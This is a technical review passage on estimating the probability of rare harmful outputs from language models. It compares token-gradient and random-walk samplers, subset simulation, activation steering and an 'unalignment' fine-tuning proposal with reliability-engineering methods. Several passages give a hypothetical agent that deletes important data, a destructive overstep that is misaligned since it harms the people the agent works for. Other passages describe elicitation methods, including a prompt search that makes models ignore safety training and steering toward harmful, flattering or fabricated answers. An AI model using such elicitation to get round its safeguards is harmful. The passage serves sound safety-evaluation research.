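Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) is an importance sampling method whose proposal, like the benchmark's input distribution, draws each token independently. If p_i(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, the proposal uses

q_i(v) proportional to p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T).

The score s_i(v) is the average gradient of the target token's logit with respect to the entry for token v at position i. The tilt gets stronger as the temperature T gets smaller.

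For example, suppose a token has an original probability of 10⁻⁴ at some position and a score of 6, while all other tokens score 0. At T = 1, the tilt multiplies the token's weight by e⁶, or about 403. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the token comes up 3.9% of the time. To compensate, the importance weight of each draw with the token at that position includes a factor of 0.0026. The full weight is the product of such factors over all positions.

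The gradient varies from string to string, so the scores have to be averages over the strings that the proposal produces, but the proposal depends on the scores. Wu and Hilton therefore alternate between updating the two. They draw strings from the current proposal, use the gradients at those strings to update the scores, and then use the new scores to update the proposal.

When engineers shift the mean of a Gaussian, they are applying an exponential tilt. For example, multiplying the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 by exp(6x) and rescaling gives a Gaussian with mean 6 and variance 1. ITGIS applies the same operation to tokens, which have no mean to shift.

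The weakness of ITGIS is that it treats positions separately. A model might produce the target token after "New York" and "Los Angeles", but not after "New Angeles" or "Los York". The tilt raises the probability of "New" and "Los" at one position and "York" and "Angeles" at the next. If it raises them equally, half of the draws that contain one raised word at each position are useless mixtures. With a hundred such pairs, 99% would be. Averaging can also hide a word entirely. If a word raises the target's logit in some contexts and lowers it by as much in others, its average score is zero and the tilt leaves it as rare as before.

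### A random walk through whole strings

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole strings. Write L(x) for the target token's logit on the string x. The proposal is

q(x) proportional to p(x) · exp(L(x)/T),

so "New York" can become common without "New Angeles". But this q is not a product over positions, and no one can draw from it directly. Wu and Hilton use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to build a random walk that visits each string, in the long run, as often as q requires. One step goes as follows:

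1. Pick a position in the current string at random.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the one-hot entries at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token, favouring those with a high gradient.
4. Run the model on the new string, and move to it with a probability that corrects for the bias in step 3. Otherwise stay at the current string.

Wu and Hilton propose replacements using a method adapted from greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. They discard an initial stretch of strings. Of the rest, those on which the model outputs the target token count toward the estimate, with weights proportional to exp(−L(x)/T). The constant of proportionality is the average of exp(L(x)/T) under the original distribution. This average is also unknown, which adds a source of error that ITGIS doesn't have.

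Another drawback is that successive strings differ in at most one token. For a string of 33 tokens, the walk takes 135 steps on average to pick every position at least once. At one model call per step, 65,536 calls would cover fewer than 500 such rounds, even if the walk accepted every replacement. ITGIS can use every call on a fresh string.

Both methods require the probability of an input, or at least the ratio between the probabilities of two inputs. These are easy to compute in the benchmark, where the probability of a string is a product of known factors. Parulekar and Liu list this requirement among the drawbacks of searching through inputs. It would rule out both methods for a distribution that someone can sample but cannot write down, such as the messages that users send.

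### Which search does better

The table gives Wu and Hilton's losses, averaged over the eight input distributions. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.40, and one ten times too low scores 6.70.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ITGIS is better on the smallest model, the two methods are nearly equal on the middle one, and MHIS is clearly better on the largest, probably because deeper models respond more to combinations of tokens. With a single layer, the contributions of different tokens to the final logit stay closer to a sum, which ITGIS can capture with its separate tilts. Additional layers can act on combinations that earlier layers have formed, and only MHIS takes these into account. The one-layer model has fewer combinations to find, so the drawbacks of MHIS's random walk probably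 matter more there.

Three models provide limited evidence of a trend with depth. ITGIS gets steadily worse with depth, which fits the explanation well, but the explanation doesn't predict that MHIS would do better on four layers than on one or two.

The losses also show that the task remains hard. If the targets' probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, using the best single guess for every target would score about 2.4. Both methods beat that, but not by a wide margin. Moreover, Wu and Hilton computed the losses after applying a fitted correction that replaces estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu plotted the uncorrected estimates and found that for the rarest targets both methods frequently return exactly zero, because they never find an input that produces the target.

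In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to reduce the compute MHIS requires. The original method runs a full forward and backward pass through the model for each proposed replacement, even if the walk then rejects it. Their version, called delayed acceptance, first screens each replacement with a lightweight test based on gradients. It runs the model only on replacements that pass, then applies the usual acceptance rule to them.

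They tested both versions on 350 targets. On the one-layer model, delayed acceptance cut the running time by 16.4% with comparable accuracy, and it also saved time on the two larger models in the benchmark. The gain is useful but small. The 16.4% saving would allow about 20% more steps in the same running time, which would reduce the random error by about 9% if the steps were independent.

Their more important results are on GPT-2, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2019, where the estimates from both versions were far from the reference values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates are too low because, with only 65,536 model calls and targets near 10⁻⁹, the walk rarely reaches the strings that contribute most to the probability. If so, reducing the compute needed to screen replacements would not be enough. MHIS improved relative to ITGIS between one and four layers, but that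 does not mean it will keep working on bigger models.

### What engineers already do with discrete inputs

Reliability engineering already studies problems with discrete inputs, mainly in network reliability, which concerns power grids, water pipes and roads. In the simplest version, each link either works or doesn't, and the question is how likely two given points are to lose their connection. Other versions concern whether the maximum flow between two points falls below the demand.

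*Reliability of Critical Infrastructure Networks* (Zuev and Beer, 2017) states the general network reliability problem in the same form as the structural one. The random vector lists the state of every link, and the network fails if a measure of its performance drops below a threshold. This vector can be much longer than a prompt. The power grid of the western United States has more than 6,000 links, and California's road network has more than 2.5 million.

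The best-known solution is in *General network reliability problem and its efficient solution by Subset Simulation* (Zuev, Wu and Beck, 2015), which applies the engineers' standard splitting method to the maximum flow through two kinds of artificial network. In the framework that Zuev and Beer describe, however, the inputs are continuous, because a link can be partly working, with a state anywhere from 0 to 1.

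Chan and colleagues adapt subset simulation to discrete systems. The standard method sets each intermediate threshold so that a fixed share of the samples, often a tenth, passes it. In a network of on-off components, many samples have exactly the same performance, so the threshold is ambiguous. If all the samples tie, the method can get stuck before it reaches any failures. Chan and colleagues let the share and the number of samples vary from one level to the next, so that enough samples always pass.

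One of Chan and colleagues' two methods for moving from one sample to the next is a random walk in standard normal space. It relies on the same mapping from Gaussian variables as the three-token example, but the mapping causes no trouble here because a component's states have a natural order. If a pipe can carry 0%, 50% or 100% of its full capacity, a small step down in u either leaves the capacity unchanged or lowers it to the next value. They also don't need a gradient, because they never look for a design point.

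Their other method, for problems in which all inputs are discrete, draws each new candidate independently of the current state instead of taking small steps. The proposal distribution is built from the samples that earlier levels discarded. They observe that a network's failing states typically gather around several separate configurations, and that a local walk has trouble moving between them. Strings that produce a target token may well form separate groups too, as "New York" and "Los Angeles" do, so this idea could be relevant to language models.

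Many networks, unlike strings of tokens, are also coherent, which means that repairing a component never makes the system worse. A maximum flow, for example, cannot fall when a link's capacity rises. Coherence lets one evaluation determine the outcome of many states. Suppose a network of ten links fails when only links 2, 5 and 9 are down. It must then fail in every state where those three are down, whether or not the others work, so one evaluation settles 128 of the 1,024 possible states. Engineers are still developing methods for coherent systems, such as the one in *Reference-state System Reliability method for scalable uncertainty quantification of coherent systems* (2026).

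Coherence also makes it easier to choose a proposal for importance sampling. To make failures of a coherent network more common, one raises the probability that its components break, which is the right direction for every component. A token has no better or worse state, and whether it favours the target can depend on all the other tokens in the string. Knowing that one string produces the target does not establish whether any other string does. ITGIS and MHIS therefore have to use gradients to estimate the right direction separately for each target, whereas for a coherent network it is known in advance.

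Not every network has this advantage. In a power grid, an extra working line can redirect current and overload another line, which may cause the system to fail. Zuev and Beer also stress that their version of subset simulation oversimplifies by requiring components to be independent, because the failure of one link often makes its neighbours more likely to fail. Wu and Hilton make the same kind of simplification in their benchmark by drawing tokens independently, whereas tokens in ordinary text depend on one another.

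The other big difference is the number of states each input can take. An independent proposal for 6,000 on-off links has 6,000 probabilities to set. A proposal for 33 tokens can have about 1.6 million, if every token in the vocabulary may occur at every position. This matters for the cross-entropy method, which engineers use to find a proposal by repeatedly drawing samples, giving more weight to those closer to failure, and refitting the proposal to them. In 65,536 sampled strings, each token would appear at a given position only 1.4 times on average if all tokens were equally likely, which is too little data to refit from counts alone. The one-hot gradient avoids this problem because it assigns a score even to tokens that no sample contains.

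Chan, Papaioannou and Straub address the weakness of ITGIS in *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (2023), which extends the cross-entropy method. Their proposal is a mixture of several distributions over discrete states. Each distribution can treat the components of the input as independent while the mixture as a whole does not. For the two cities, one distribution could favour "New" followed by "York" and the other "Los" followed by "Angeles", and almost no draws would go to useless combinations. Fitting such a mixture to a language model's inputs would require replacing most of the counting with gradients and averaging the gradients separately within each distribution.

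## Failure scores and intermediate levels

The argument for borrowing the engineers' test problems also depends on safe cases having a numerical score that shows how close each one came to failing. Splitting uses this score directly to replace one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones.

### How splitting works

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains the idea with coin flips. The probability of thirty heads in a row is about 10⁻⁹, which is hard to estimate by flipping coins. But it is also the product of thirty conditional probabilities, each the chance of another head given that every flip so far was heads. Each of these is 1/2, which is easy to estimate.

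For a structure, the limit-state function g supplies the steps. Choose thresholds that fall towards zero, and let F₁, F₂ and so on up to F_m be the sets of inputs for which g is below each threshold. Every failure lies in all of these sets, so the failure probability is

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ given F₁) · … · P(F given F_m).

Subset simulation chooses the thresholds as it goes along:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the true distribution and evaluate g on each.
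2. Keep the 100 inputs with the lowest g as seeds, and place the threshold just above them. The estimated probability of getting below it is then 0.1.
3. Start a random walk from each seed and reject any step that takes g back above the threshold. Ten points from each walk, including the seed, give 1,000 new inputs, all below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs are failures. The estimate is 0.1 multiplied by itself once for each threshold, times the share of failures in the last set.

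Statisticians call closely related methods adaptive multilevel splitting. According to Yang and colleagues, Webb and others applied one of these methods to image-processing neural networks in 2019, using a safety score to define the levels.

Suppose that p = 10⁻⁹ and that every level has a conditional probability of exactly 0.1. There are then nine factors to estimate, each from its own set of 1,000 samples. The first set takes 1,000 evaluations of g and each of the other eight takes 900, because the seeds already have their values, for a total of 8,200. Each factor has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 9.5%. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, and the relative error of the product is

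√(9 × 0.009) = 28%.

Plain Monte Carlo would need about 12 billion draws to be as accurate. The table gives the cost of a relative error of 10%.

| | Samples per level | Evaluations in total |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting, independent samples | 8,100 | 66,420 |
| Splitting, correlated samples (γ = 3) | 29,700 | 243,540 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | | 10¹¹ |

The first row is idealised because it treats the samples as independent. Successive points of a random walk resemble each other, so they carry less information. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) gives the usual correction, which multiplies the squared error of each factor after the first by 1 + γ, where γ measures the correlation within the walks. With γ = 3, a thousand samples carry as much information as 250 independent ones, and the relative error of the 8,200-evaluation run rises from 28% to 54%.

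Zuev demonstrates the method on a flat boundary with a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. One run with 9,100 evaluations gave 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 58% too high. The idealised formula gives a relative error of 30%. A single run proves little, but an error of this size is unsurprising with correlated samples. Plain Monte Carlo with 9,100 draws would almost certainly have returned zero.

### A score that leads the wrong way

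These error formulas assume that the random walks reach every important part of each level. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017), the preprint of his 2019 paper of counterexamples, Breitung constructed functions for which they don't. One is the piecewise linear function on which the search can miss the design point (4, 0). The system fails when u₁ reaches 4 or u₂ reaches 5, and the u₁ branch holds 99% of the failure probability. But near the origin, the u₂ piece of g falls ten times as fast as the u₁ piece, and the reverse is true closer to failure.

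The table shows which inputs belong to each level if every level has exactly a tenth of the probability of the one before.

| Probability of the level | Included if u₁ is above | Included if u₂ is above | Share of the u₁ branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.61 | about half |
| 0.01 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.81 | 3.11 | 7% |
| 0.0001 | 3.89 | 3.89 | about half |
| Failure, 0.000032 | 4 | 5 | 99% |

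The u₁ branch almost vanishes at the second level and then recovers. Of 500 samples from the first level, an average of only 0.47 lie in the u₁ part of the second, so that part would be empty in 62% of runs even if the samples were independent. Once it is empty, a walk on the u₂ side can reach it only by a very unlikely jump.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran subset simulation on this function 100 times with 500 samples per level. In 77 runs, it never reached the area around the design point and found only the u₂ branch, whose probability is about a hundredth of the true value. The average of all 100 estimates was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, fairly close to the reference value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, even though almost no single run gave a usable answer. The other 23 runs must therefore have averaged about 10⁻⁴, three times too high.

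Kanjilal and Bect repeated the experiment 10,000 times, with levels of probability 0.2. The average estimate was again about right, but most runs again gave estimates that were far too low. With about 8,400 evaluations, subset simulation had a relative error of 192%. The formula for plain Monte Carlo gives 193% for the same number of draws, so the score provides no advantage on this function.

The choice of failure score g can also cause this problem. Suppose a system fails when u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ drops below −4. If g is the smaller of 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, the samples correctly move toward u₂ = −4, where 99% of the failure probability lies. Multiplying the second expression by 10 leaves the failure region unchanged, but the u₂ branch now makes up only 1% of the level with probability 0.01, as in Breitung's function. FORM avoids this weakness because the design point depends only on where g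 is zero. In *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* (2017), Yang, Cao and colleagues, including Siu-Kui Au, who introduced subset simulation with James Beck in 2001, studied the effect of such rewritings and proposed an improvement.

Other engineers have developed methods that keep the branches apart. Kinnear and DiazDelaO test the midpoints between pairs of samples. A midpoint further from failure than both samples suggests that they lie in separate regions, and the method then runs splitting in each region independently. Kanjilal and Bect divide the space into sectors around the origin and give each sector its own thresholds. With 500 samples per level, ordinary subset simulation was typically wrong by a factor of about 80 on Breitung's function. Dividing the space into upper and lower halves reduced this to a factor of about 3. Dividing it into left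 and right halves didn't help, because the right half contains the whole u₁ branch and half of the u₂ branch, so the two still share thresholds. Choosing a good division therefore requires some idea of where the failures are. Dividing every axis at zero avoids this choice but produces 1,024 sectors with only ten variables.

Losing a branch does not always bias the estimate. Breitung also tested a function of the form c − |u₁u₂|, which has four equally probable branches. Only 9 of his 50 runs found all four, and he warned that this might lead to systematic underestimates. On a function of the same form, Kanjilal and Bect found that the average estimate over 10,000 runs was, if anything, slightly too high. The estimate is the product of the shares of samples that pass each threshold. When the branches are alike, these shares are the same in every branch, so a run that loses one by chance still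 has about the right product. Losing a branch does harm when scores improve at different rates in different branches.

Breitung objects more broadly that the user gets no warning. More samples would correct any of his examples, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell when more are needed. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, a manual page for a reliability software package, raises the same concern and advises users to use what they know about the physical system. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) uses the piecewise linear function to test a method that fits approximations to g. Most runs made the system look too safe at first, then found the main branch.

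### Scores for language models

In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, a natural score for any input is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. This logit margin is positive when the model outputs the target and negative when it doesn't, and an input with a margin of −0.1 comes much closer to producing the target than one with a margin of −10.

Splitting could use the margin directly. It would keep the 10% of random strings with the highest margins, change their tokens at random, and reject any change that takes a string's margin below the cutoff for that 10%. In the ideal case, splitting needs almost exactly the benchmark's budget of 65,536 model calls to reach a relative error of 10% at p = 10⁻⁹. Walks that change one token at a time would need more calls.

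The margin is a better score than the one MHIS uses, which is the target's logit alone. If the target has a logit of 12 and another token has 14, the model is further from producing the target than if the two logits are 9 and 9.5, even though the target's logit is higher.

Even so, the margin could mislead splitting as Breitung's function does. Suppose that one common word raises the margin slightly, while a pair of words raises it enough to produce the target, but only when both are present. The early levels would fill with strings containing the common word. If most of the target's probability comes from the pair, a run could easily lose the pair before it affects the score.

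Wu and Hilton's simplest estimator uses the margin differently. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the margins of ordinary random inputs and calculates the probability of a positive margin from the fit. It did barely better than guessing the same probability for every target, so the margin's typical size and spread are a poor guide to its extremes. This result doesn't rule out splitting, which collects new samples at each level and so doesn't have to assume a shape for the tail.

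Many events that worry developers, such as Yang and colleagues' example of an agent that deletes important data, have no score of this kind. With only the indicator, a thousand harmless runs all score 0. Any threshold keeps all of them or none, so splitting is no better than plain sampling.

### The ideal score contains the answer

In principle, there is a perfect score for any event in a model's output. Write h(y₁…y_k) for the probability that the event eventually happens, given that the first k tokens are y₁ to y_k. The model next produces some token u, with probability p(u | y₁…y_k), and the event then happens with probability h(y₁…y_k u). Adding up over all possible next tokens gives

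h(y₁…y_k) = Σ_u p(u | y₁…y_k) · h(y₁…y_k u).

No randomness remains once the output is complete, so h is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Yang and colleagues use this recursion to show why the ideal score is unattainable.

Consider an agent that makes just two choices. It first picks a command, which is "delete" with probability 0.01 and harmless otherwise. If it picks "delete", it then chooses the important folder with probability 0.001. Working backwards, h is 0.001 after "delete" and 0 after a harmless command. Before the agent has done anything, h is

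0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0 = 10⁻⁵.

In general, the score h before the first token is the unknown probability that the rare event happens at all, so anyone who can compute it has already solved the problem.

Knowing h would make both splitting and importance sampling much easier. For splitting, it provides well-spaced levels. A run that reaches a score of c goes on to produce the event with probability at least c, so if the event has probability p, at most a share p/c of runs can reach c. The starting score is p, so at most a tenth of runs reach ten times that score, and at most a hundredth reach a hundred times it.

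Importance sampling would draw each next token with its original probability multiplied by the ratio of h after the token to h before it. Over a whole output, these ratios multiply to 1/p, because every h cancels except the last, which is 1, and the first, which is p. Every draw would then produce the event with an importance weight of p, so a single draw would give the exact answer.

Computing h by the recursion is infeasible for a real model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so even ten tokens of output allow about 10⁴⁷ continuations. One could instead train a second model to predict h from examples, but a very rare event would provide almost no positive examples.

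### Separating the event from the search signal

Yang and colleagues respond by separating the definition of the event from the signal that guides the search. They keep the yes-or-no definition and use the signal only to make the event more common in the proposal distribution. The signal has to vary among runs in which the event doesn't happen, and raising it should tend to make the event more likely. It doesn't have to mark the event's exact boundary, because the original definition still determines which draws count and the importance weights correct for the change in distribution.

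They give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A signal for the whole sequence would be hard to construct, but the event can't happen without the delete command, and the model's probability of writing that command is easy to compute. A search that raises this probability will also produce many attempts in which the agent lacks the necessary permissions, and these attempts count as zero.

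A signal that is too broad, like this one, wastes samples, but one that is too narrow can give the wrong answer without any warning. Suppose an event has probability 10⁻⁹ and can happen in two equally likely ways. A broad signal might lead to a proposal under which only 10% of draws produce the event, with both ways still equally common. Reducing the relative error to 10% then takes about 900 draws. A narrow signal might make one way happen in half of all draws and leave the other as rare as before. After 900 draws, the estimate is close to half the true probability, yet its apparent relative error is only about 3%. The same problem occurs when a proposal covers only one of two equally important design points.

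In theory, importance sampling still gives the right answer on average in the narrow case, but splitting on a narrow signal may not. The product formula for splitting requires every failure to lie inside every level. If part of the event has a low signal, the last level leaves it out and the estimate is too low on average.

It can be hard to tell whether a signal is too narrow. A signal based on the delete command, for instance, misses some cases of the event "the agent deleted important data", because an agent can also destroy data by overwriting a file with an empty one. Engineers have the same difficulty knowing whether they have found every design point. Yang and colleagues' regulariser, a penalty that keeps the proposal close to the original model, can limit the spread of the weights, but they acknowledge that it can't recover parts of the event that the signal systematically misses.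 A signal can also be too broad. In their preliminary experiments, the estimates became less accurate as the signal covered more cases outside the event.

### A trigger with a flat score

Some rare events provide no intermediate signal to guide a search. Suppose a model produces the target token only if three particular tokens appear at three particular positions. Such a pattern is called a trigger, a specific input pattern that alone causes the rare output. If each token has a probability of 1/1,000 at its position and the positions are independent, the rare-event probability is 10⁻⁹.

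A single unit in a neural network can detect this trigger. It adds 1 for each correct token, subtracts 2, and replaces any negative result with 0. Its output is therefore 1 if all three tokens are correct and 0 otherwise. If the logit margin depends only on this unit, the margin doesn't change until all three are correct.

Splitting can't set a threshold because all the samples tie. Chan and colleagues' remedy for ties in networks doesn't help either, since it needs some samples to score better than the rest. The gradients that guide ITGIS and MHIS are zero. All these methods can only guess, so they almost always return zero within the benchmark's budget. That result is not evidence that the model has no trigger.

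The score doesn't have to be flat for this event. If the score were the number of correct tokens, splitting would need only three levels, and 100,000 independent samples at each would estimate the probability to within about 21%. If the three tokens come in order, the ideal score also rises, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, then to 10⁻³ and finally to 1.

The score is flat only at the output. Before the unit replaces negative numbers with 0, its value is −2, −1, 0 or 1, depending on how many tokens are correct. Someone who found this unit could use the hidden value as a score, or skip the search and estimate each token's probability separately. In 100,000 ordinary random strings, each of the three tokens appears at its position about 100 times, which gives its probability to within about 10%. Multiplying the three estimates gives the rare-event probability to within about 17%, even though the sample almost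 certainly contains no complete trigger.

This calculation works because the tokens are independent and the unit's role is known. In a trained network, the same check could be spread over many units. Still, it is an example of estimating the probability of a failure without having found one.

### A hash that nobody can invert

Wu and Hilton give a more extreme example, in which looking inside the model doesn't help find a failing input. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and the event is that it outputs one particular hash. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Computing the hash is easy, but finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible.

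Importance sampling needs examples of such inputs, and splitting needs near misses that lead to them. Neither helps here, because an input whose hash matches most of the target's bits is no closer to an input whose hash matches all of them. The probability is still easy to estimate. If the hash behaves like 256 fair coin flips, each output has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

That estimate is reasonable if the inputs are varied enough. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵⁴ strings of 33 tokens from Wu and Hilton's vocabulary and only about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so if all strings are equally likely, all hashes should be almost equally likely too. But if the input is a single token, there are at most 48,262 different outputs, so nearly every hash has a probability of exactly zero.

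The assumption of randomness can also fail because of how someone chose the event. Suppose they took an input with probability 10⁻⁹ and made its hash the target. The true probability is about 10⁻⁹, but treating the hash as random gives 10⁻⁷⁷. A search would almost certainly fail too, because it would have to guess the input. Only someone who knew how the target was chosen could estimate the probability correctly.

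The hash example proves that finding a failure can be much harder than estimating its probability, but it doesn't prove that this is common in language models. In Wu and Hilton's own benchmark, methods that search for inputs did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values. But the benchmark's models are small, and even in them the searches often found nothing for the rarest targets.

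Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't need to find failures, partly because a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the output and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. An estimate that doesn't depend on such inputs could, if accurate, help reduce the probability of failures that no search has found.

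## Rare outputs that come from the model's own sampling

The third premise of the argument for borrowing engineers' test problems is that a simple change to the sampling distribution is enough to produce failures. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, moving the mean from 0 to 6 made half of the draws fail. For an output-side event, the prompt is fixed and the model samples its answer one token at a time, so the change has to work across a sequence of random choices. Each choice it alters multiplies the importance weight by another factor.

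### One factor per token

Let an answer consist of the tokens y₁ to y_L. The model draws each token with a probability p that depends on the tokens before it, and the proposal does the same with its own probabilities q. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the importance weight is a product too:

w(y) = p(y₁)/q(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁)/q(y₂ | y₁) · … · p(y_L | y₁…y_{L−1})/q(y_L | y₁…y_{L−1}).

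Yang and colleagues point out that modest differences at each token can compound into very uneven weights. The number of factors in each weight depends only on the length of the answer, because the proposal doesn't sample the prompt.

Suppose that the logarithm of each factor is an independent Gaussian variable with standard deviation 0.2, so that the model and the proposal typically disagree by about 20% on each token. The variances add up, and log w has variance 0.04L. The effective share of samples is the squared mean of the weights divided by the mean of their squares, and in this case it equals

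exp(−0.04L).

At 100 tokens, the effective sample size is 1.8% of the number of draws, so a thousand draws are equivalent to about 18 equally weighted ones. At 500 tokens, the fraction is 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The importance weights average 1 in the long run, but half of them lie below exp(−0.02L) for an output of L tokens, which is 0.14 at 100 tokens and 0.00005 at 500. As a result, the estimate is usually too low and the error goes unnoticed, as also happens when a proposal misses part of the event.

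Gaussian problems with many variables have the same trouble. If an engineer shifts the mean of one standard Gaussian variable by 0.2, the log-weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, so shifting L variables by 0.2 each also leaves an effective share of exp(−0.04L). Au and Beck's condition on the proposal's variance, from *Important sampling in high dimensions* (2003), guards against the same build-up. In that paper, they also suggest that proposals based on random preliminary samples generally don't work with many variables. Fitting errors could be the cause. A mean fitted to 100 samples is off by about 0.1, and over 500 variables these errors alone cut the effective share to exp(−5), or 0.7%.

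Engineering problems with hundreds of variables are therefore a reasonable test of whether an estimator keeps its weights stable, but the standard benchmark suites contain very few of them.

### Only the weights inside the event count

The effective share over all draws can also make an estimate look much worse than it is. For the shift from 0 to 6, the share is exp(−36), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, yet 690 draws were enough for a relative error of 10%. Draws that don't fail contribute zero to the estimate, so uneven weights among them don't affect it.

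Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into the two parts that do matter. Let r be the share of the proposal's draws that produce the event. Let χ² be the variance of the weights among those draws, divided by the square of their mean. With N draws, the squared relative error is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term measures how rare the event is among the draws, and it is zero if every draw produces the event. The second measures how uneven the weights are, and it is zero if the proposal makes every event answer more likely by the same factor. In the Gaussian example, r is 0.5 and χ² is about 2.9, so the bracket is about 6.9, which gives the 690 draws.

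Making the event common therefore isn't enough. The table assumes a proposal that produces the event in 30% of draws, with the same scatter of 0.2 per token among those draws.

| Tokens in the answer | Effective share within the event | Draws for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 400 |
| 50 | 14% | 2,400 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |

At 500 tokens, this proposal needs more draws than plain sampling does for an event with probability 10⁻⁹.

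The decay can be avoided, because a proposal doesn't have to differ from the model at every token. Suppose an agent deletes important data only if it first picks the command "delete", which has probability 0.01. A proposal that raises this to 0.5 and changes no other choice gives every deletion the same weight, 0.02, whether the run lasts ten tokens or ten thousand. Such a change is hard to find when the event can happen in many ways.

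### Steering the model's activations

Angell and colleagues build their proposal with activation steering. They record a model's internal vectors on harmful and harmless examples and take the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's internal vectors as it generates text makes harmful answers more likely.

They then use two methods to keep the weights even. First, they mix the steered and original probabilities at every token. If the original model has a share α in the mixture, no factor can exceed 1/α. This is a weak guarantee for long answers: with α = 0.9, a hundred factors could still multiply to about 38,000. Second, they return to the original model after a set number of tokens, so that all later factors are exactly 1. With a scatter of 0.2 per token, switching after 20 tokens would leave an effective share of 45% for answers of any length.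 Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point with a version of the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests, and apply a single proposal to all requests.

They tested this on five models of up to about 14 billion parameters, using the 313 harmful requests for which they had drawn 10,000 ordinary answers each. They report that importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 draws can be enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often two of the models flatter the user or make things up, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two traits.

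The reference values make it hard to judge the method on rarer outputs. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a reference of 10⁻⁴ with a relative error of 100%. Even ten harmful answers give a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answers, which biases the remaining references upwards. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference is at least ten times too high. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which the comparison does not confirm.

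Yang and colleagues did not run this method on the rarer events they studied. They argue that it needs examples of the behaviour to build the steering vector and actual occurrences of the event to tune the proposal, and that collecting these is itself a rare-event problem.

### Methods without token factors

Some methods avoid the product of factors. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* noted that certain kinds of Monte Carlo simulation can handle many variables. Subset simulation, for example, multiplies shares of samples and has no importance weights that could decay.

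Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a random walk through complete answers. They give each answer y a score S(y) and want the walk to visit answers in proportion to

p(y) · exp(−λS(y)),

where a negative λ favours high scores and a positive one favours low scores. At each step, they cut the current answer at a random position, generate a new ending, and accept or reject the result by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Physicists developed this scheme, called transition path sampling, to study rare changes in molecules.

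The original probability p(y) appears in both the target and the walk's distribution, so it cancels from the importance weight, which then depends only on the score. Two answers with the same score have the same weight, regardless of their length or other tokens. Dorman and colleagues run walks at several values of λ and combine them with a method from computational chemistry, which also estimates the unknown constants that make each distribution sum to 1. However, successive answers share their openings, and the walk still has to reach the event.

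Dorman and colleagues demonstrate the method on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They ask how often it writes text that is hard to read, by a standard readability index, and how often it writes text that is unusually probable or improbable. In each case, the same score defines the event and guides the walk. Their framework also allows a separate score to guide the walk, which matters when the event has only a yes-or-no outcome.

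The Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues draws every token from the original model, so it doesn't need a trained proposal either. It periodically shifts its sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to reach the event. Liu and colleagues report that it is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. Like splitting, it depends on identifying promising unfinished answers.

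Yang and colleagues had less success with a related method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Their version looked two tokens ahead and copied the openings with the best scores. Over ten events with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling, because the copies were concentrated on a few openings. Since this was their own variant, we can infer little about Weighted Ensemble from the result except that losing variety is a real danger.

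### Changing the model's parameters

The method that Yang and colleagues propose, Iterative Unalignment, uses a modified copy of the model as the proposal. It repeats the following steps 300 times:

1. Draw 128 answers from the current copy.
2. Adjust the copy's parameters to raise a signal that makes the event more likely, minus a penalty for departing from the original model.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights are too uneven, and weaken it if they are more even than necessary.

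They then freeze the copy and draw fresh answers for the estimate, which considers only whether the event occurs in each answer. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position, so even answers without the event provide information.

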